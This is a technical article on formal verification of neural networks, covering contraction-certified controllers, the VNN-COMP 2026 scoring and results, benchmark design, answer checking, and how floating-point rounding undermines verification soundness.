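A verifier can avoid accumulating errors over many steps by proving that trajectories move closer together. In the one-variable loop, the derivative of x − 0.5x is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 everywhere, so the distance between any two trajectories halves at each step. Even interval arithmetic computes this derivative exactly, because it subtracts two constant slopes instead of two uncertain values.

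A continuous system is contracting on a region if the distance between any two trajectories there shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), for some c > 0. The distance can weight directions differently at different states. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train one network as the controller and another to define these weights. To prove contraction, they use CROWN-style linear bounds to limit the range of every entry of a certain matrix over a box of states. They then check that every matrix within these ranges satisfies the contraction condition. With ten state variables, checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2^100 cases, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024.

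The dependency problem also affects this matrix. With one state variable, let Θ be the square root of the weight, D its rate of change along a trajectory, and J the derivative of the closed-loop dynamics. The condition is that

2Θ²J + 2ΘD + 2cΘ² = 2Θ(D + Θ(J + c))

must never be positive. Harapanahalli and colleagues take Θ in [0.5,1], D in [−2,−1.5], J in [−1,1] and c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic then gives [−5.75,1.5] for the left side and [−5,0] for the right side, so only the second form proves contraction. They use the matrix version of that form.

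For a quadrotor with ten state variables, training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and produced a controller with a proof of convergence. The region covers tilts of up to 22.5 degrees about each of two axes and speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each coordinate. The proved convergence rate, measured in the learned distance, is c = 0.1 per second. Since the weights can range from 1 to 50, the ordinary distance between two trajectories could first grow by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. The proof does not guarantee that this ordinary distance is below its starting value until about 20 seconds have passed.

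The guarantee also requires the trajectories to stay inside the region, but Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that they do. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region and later returned. Like immrax, the method assumes a continuous controller, and it places no limits on the control inputs.

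## What the verification competition shows

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification programs every year since 2020. It covers far more networks and properties than the controlled comparisons did. In 2026, 13 programs entered, and the main track had 3,373 problems. But the competition cannot isolate the effect of a bounding method, because each program also has its own attack, splitting strategy and code.

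### The rules

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. For each instance, a tool tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Speed earns no bonus. Each team chose one of three equally priced Amazon servers, two with a graphics processor and one with more processor cores instead.

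The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. On safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, the tool NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, so it scored 0. Without the penalties on safeNLP and one other benchmark, its total would have been about 1,866 instead of 1,725.5, and it would have placed third instead of fourth.

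### The tools and their places

The table gives the results for the main track. "Wrong" includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Reported proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
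| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logical clause learning with computed bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| 7 | Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets, zonotopes, boxes | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 984.5 |
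| 9 | SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
| 10 | ACT | Computed bounds, branch and bound | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650.3 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| 12 | SobolBox | Sampling | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |
| 13 | Agate | IBP, input splitting | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN won the competition. Its team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but it scored the full 100 on each of the other 17, so the team's own benchmarks did not decide the result. Vibecheck was close behind. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

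Linear bounds with branch and bound also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum. PyRAT ran on a server without a graphics processor that year, but its 2026 server had one.

The rankings are weaker evidence about the other types of set. The two star-set tools finished fifth and eleventh, but nnenum runs entirely on CPUs, and NNV uses only CPUs for its star-set computations. On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all 139 true instances, as many as the winner.

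A tool's total score also depends on how many kinds of network it supports. Bright, which placed seventh overall, handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and scored points on 11 benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000.5 points, slightly more than the 995.4 scored by PyRAT, which placed third overall.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark requires stability proofs for a drone controller and uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true instances, and no other tool proved any. Five of the 24 main benchmarks include networks with tens of millions of parameters or more. On the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances and PyRAT proved 15, though some of those instances change only a single pixel.

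### How far simple methods get

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample with a PGD attack. If the attack fails, SuperSimple computes CROWN bounds, then α-CROWN bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The attack is therefore enough to disprove most false properties, but proving most of the true ones in this competition takes more than one pass of linear bounds.

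Agate, by David Shriver, is the only entry that relies on plain IBP. It runs an attack and IBP with input splitting in parallel. A late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, so Agate received 955 penalties and finished last. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence about IBP. Its proofs are more informative because the bug did not affect them.

The next table shows the number of proofs on selected benchmarks. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues list no result for the tool.

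| Benchmark | Agate | SuperSimple | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | Vibecheck | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 85 | 54 | 139 | 137 | 130 | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 162 | 161 | 387 | 258 | 254 | 262 | 418 | 418 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 6 | – | 20 | 19 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0 | 14 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Malware classifiers | 0 | 120 | 118 | 116 | 119 | 79 | 121 | 121 |
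| CORA image classifiers | 0 | 21 | 24 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Distribution shift | 0 | 53 | 64 | 64 | 49 | – | 64 | 64 |
| Database and network systems | 0 | 26 | 163 | – | 31 | 22 | 184 | 194 |
| Certified training | 0 | 0 | 6 | – | 0 | – | 22 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 0 | 88 | – | 93 | – | 125 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | – | 0 | 75 | – | 80 | – | 139 | 139 |

On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple missed one of the 121 proofs, so this benchmark is now of little use for comparing good verifiers. On the aircraft-taxiing networks, it proved 14 of 59 instances, while eight tools that split or refine their sets proved all 59.

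Agate did best on ACAS Xu, where the networks have only five inputs. It proved 82 of the 84 true instances of properties 3 and 4, including all 54 that SuperSimple proved. Splitting can therefore make up for loose bounds when there are few inputs. On property 1, which covers a much larger input box, Agate proved 3 of 45 instances and SuperSimple none. PyRAT proved all 45, in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each.

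On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, Agate's advantage over SuperSimple shrank to a single proof. Agate proved nothing on image classifiers. These results fit the earlier calculation that input splitting becomes impractical with many inputs, but Agate is also an early version, and the operations it lacks may also explain them. Its failure on the taxiing networks, which have only four inputs, must have another cause, such as the depth of the networks or missing software features.

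The next table gives approximate median times in seconds, using only the instances that SuperSimple proved.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple | Agate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.6 |
| Distribution shift | 53 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | – |
| Aircraft taxiing | 14 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.8 | – |
| CORA image classifiers | 21 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 18.4 | – |

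The simplest methods were the slowest here, but their running times are a poor measure of how long their bounds take to compute. Agate took between 23 and 25 seconds on each of the 54 ACAS Xu instances, however easy they were, which suggests a fixed overhead such as compiling the program. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and spent part of its time on the attack.

### How the benchmarks select their instances

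Linear bounds may still prove some images robust on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, even though SuperSimple scored zero on both benchmarks. The designers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. They also trained the networks with CROWN bounds, so they may have removed many images. Even if CROWN could prove 50% of all the images robust, it would still score zero on the benchmark.

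The filter removes only images that CROWN can verify, so it may leave some that α-CROWN can verify. α,β-CROWN decided some of the remaining images in under three seconds and usually took about 20 seconds on the others, so the fast proofs may not have needed splitting. SuperSimple might have found some of these proofs if it had run on a graphics processor.

The benchmark of networks produced by certified training also over-represents hard cases. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, and sorted the results by running time. For each network, he chose two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three on which the verifier had timed out after 1,000 seconds. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original 60,000 problems.

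In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 properties and found counterexamples to 11. Some proofs took about eight minutes. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but neither it nor Agate proved any properties. The benchmark contains few easy images, so these results do not show that IBP fails on most images for these networks.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare the networks themselves. In the table of the four CIFAR-10 networks, the last column adds the undecided images to those certified, which gives an upper limit on the share that is truly robust.

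| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Seven layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At ε = 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust. The undecided share is much smaller at 8/255.

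Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, takes networks and properties from earlier competitions and makes them harder to verify. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. The benchmark includes both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96 instances where the property holds, while PyRAT proved 70 and SuperSimple proved 28.

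### Checking the answers

The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs are much harder to check, and the organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Some of the "proofs" in the results are therefore not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs with an optimiser, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found violate the property. Its developer calls these answers unsound because the search can miss a violation. SobolBox still got the full score on the taxiing and lattice networks. NNV and n2v also include methods with only probabilistic guarantees.

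ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark of vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The benchmark's designers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "holds" would have received the same score as ACT. ACT's answers may be correct, but the competition cannot confirm this. Those answers also reduced α,β-CROWN's scaled score to 61.5.

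Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. In SAT ReLU, each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula whose answer the designer already knows. The encoding resembles the construction of Sälzer and Lange. Half of the 100 formulas are satisfiable, and four tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave the correct result for all 100. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple's attack found none.

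The organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. A true property could therefore appear false, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The new rules require the input to lie exactly inside the allowed region. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and distinguish three cases.

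- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool earns 10 points, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns 10 points, but the others receive no penalty.
- In all other cases, the answer is wrong.

In the running example, the claim that y never exceeds 2.00005 is true. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which is 0.00005 short of a violation, yet a tool earns points for submitting it as a counterexample. A tool that proves the claim also earns points. The input (1.00005, 0) gives y = 2.0001, which exceeds the limit, but the organisers reject it because it lies outside the input box.

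Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the program carries out the arithmetic. In the long term, they want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks in use

Even a correct proof is usually about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1.

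Interval arithmetic with safe rounding does not always cover both results, 0 and 1. Evaluating from left to right gives [0,2], which contains both. Evaluating in the other order gives exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers but misses the 0 that the network might return.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this problem affects IBP in general. IBP's bounds always contain the real-number result. To guarantee that they also contain the result of the network in use, the verifier must identify which orders of operations give the smallest and largest values. Parallel processors can change the order from one run to the next.

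Keeping dependencies does not solve the problem, because terms that cancel in symbolic methods such as affine arithmetic may not cancel in the network itself due to rounding. Szász and colleagues reach the same conclusion about these methods.

An attacker can exploit this. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their predictions in a chosen environment. These networks misled every verifier they tested. Switching the verifier to exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the idealised network.

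For such an attack, the attacker must control the network's weights and know where it will run. In an ordinary network, rounding differences should matter mainly when an output is very close to the limit. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding errors have known bounds that a proof can include.
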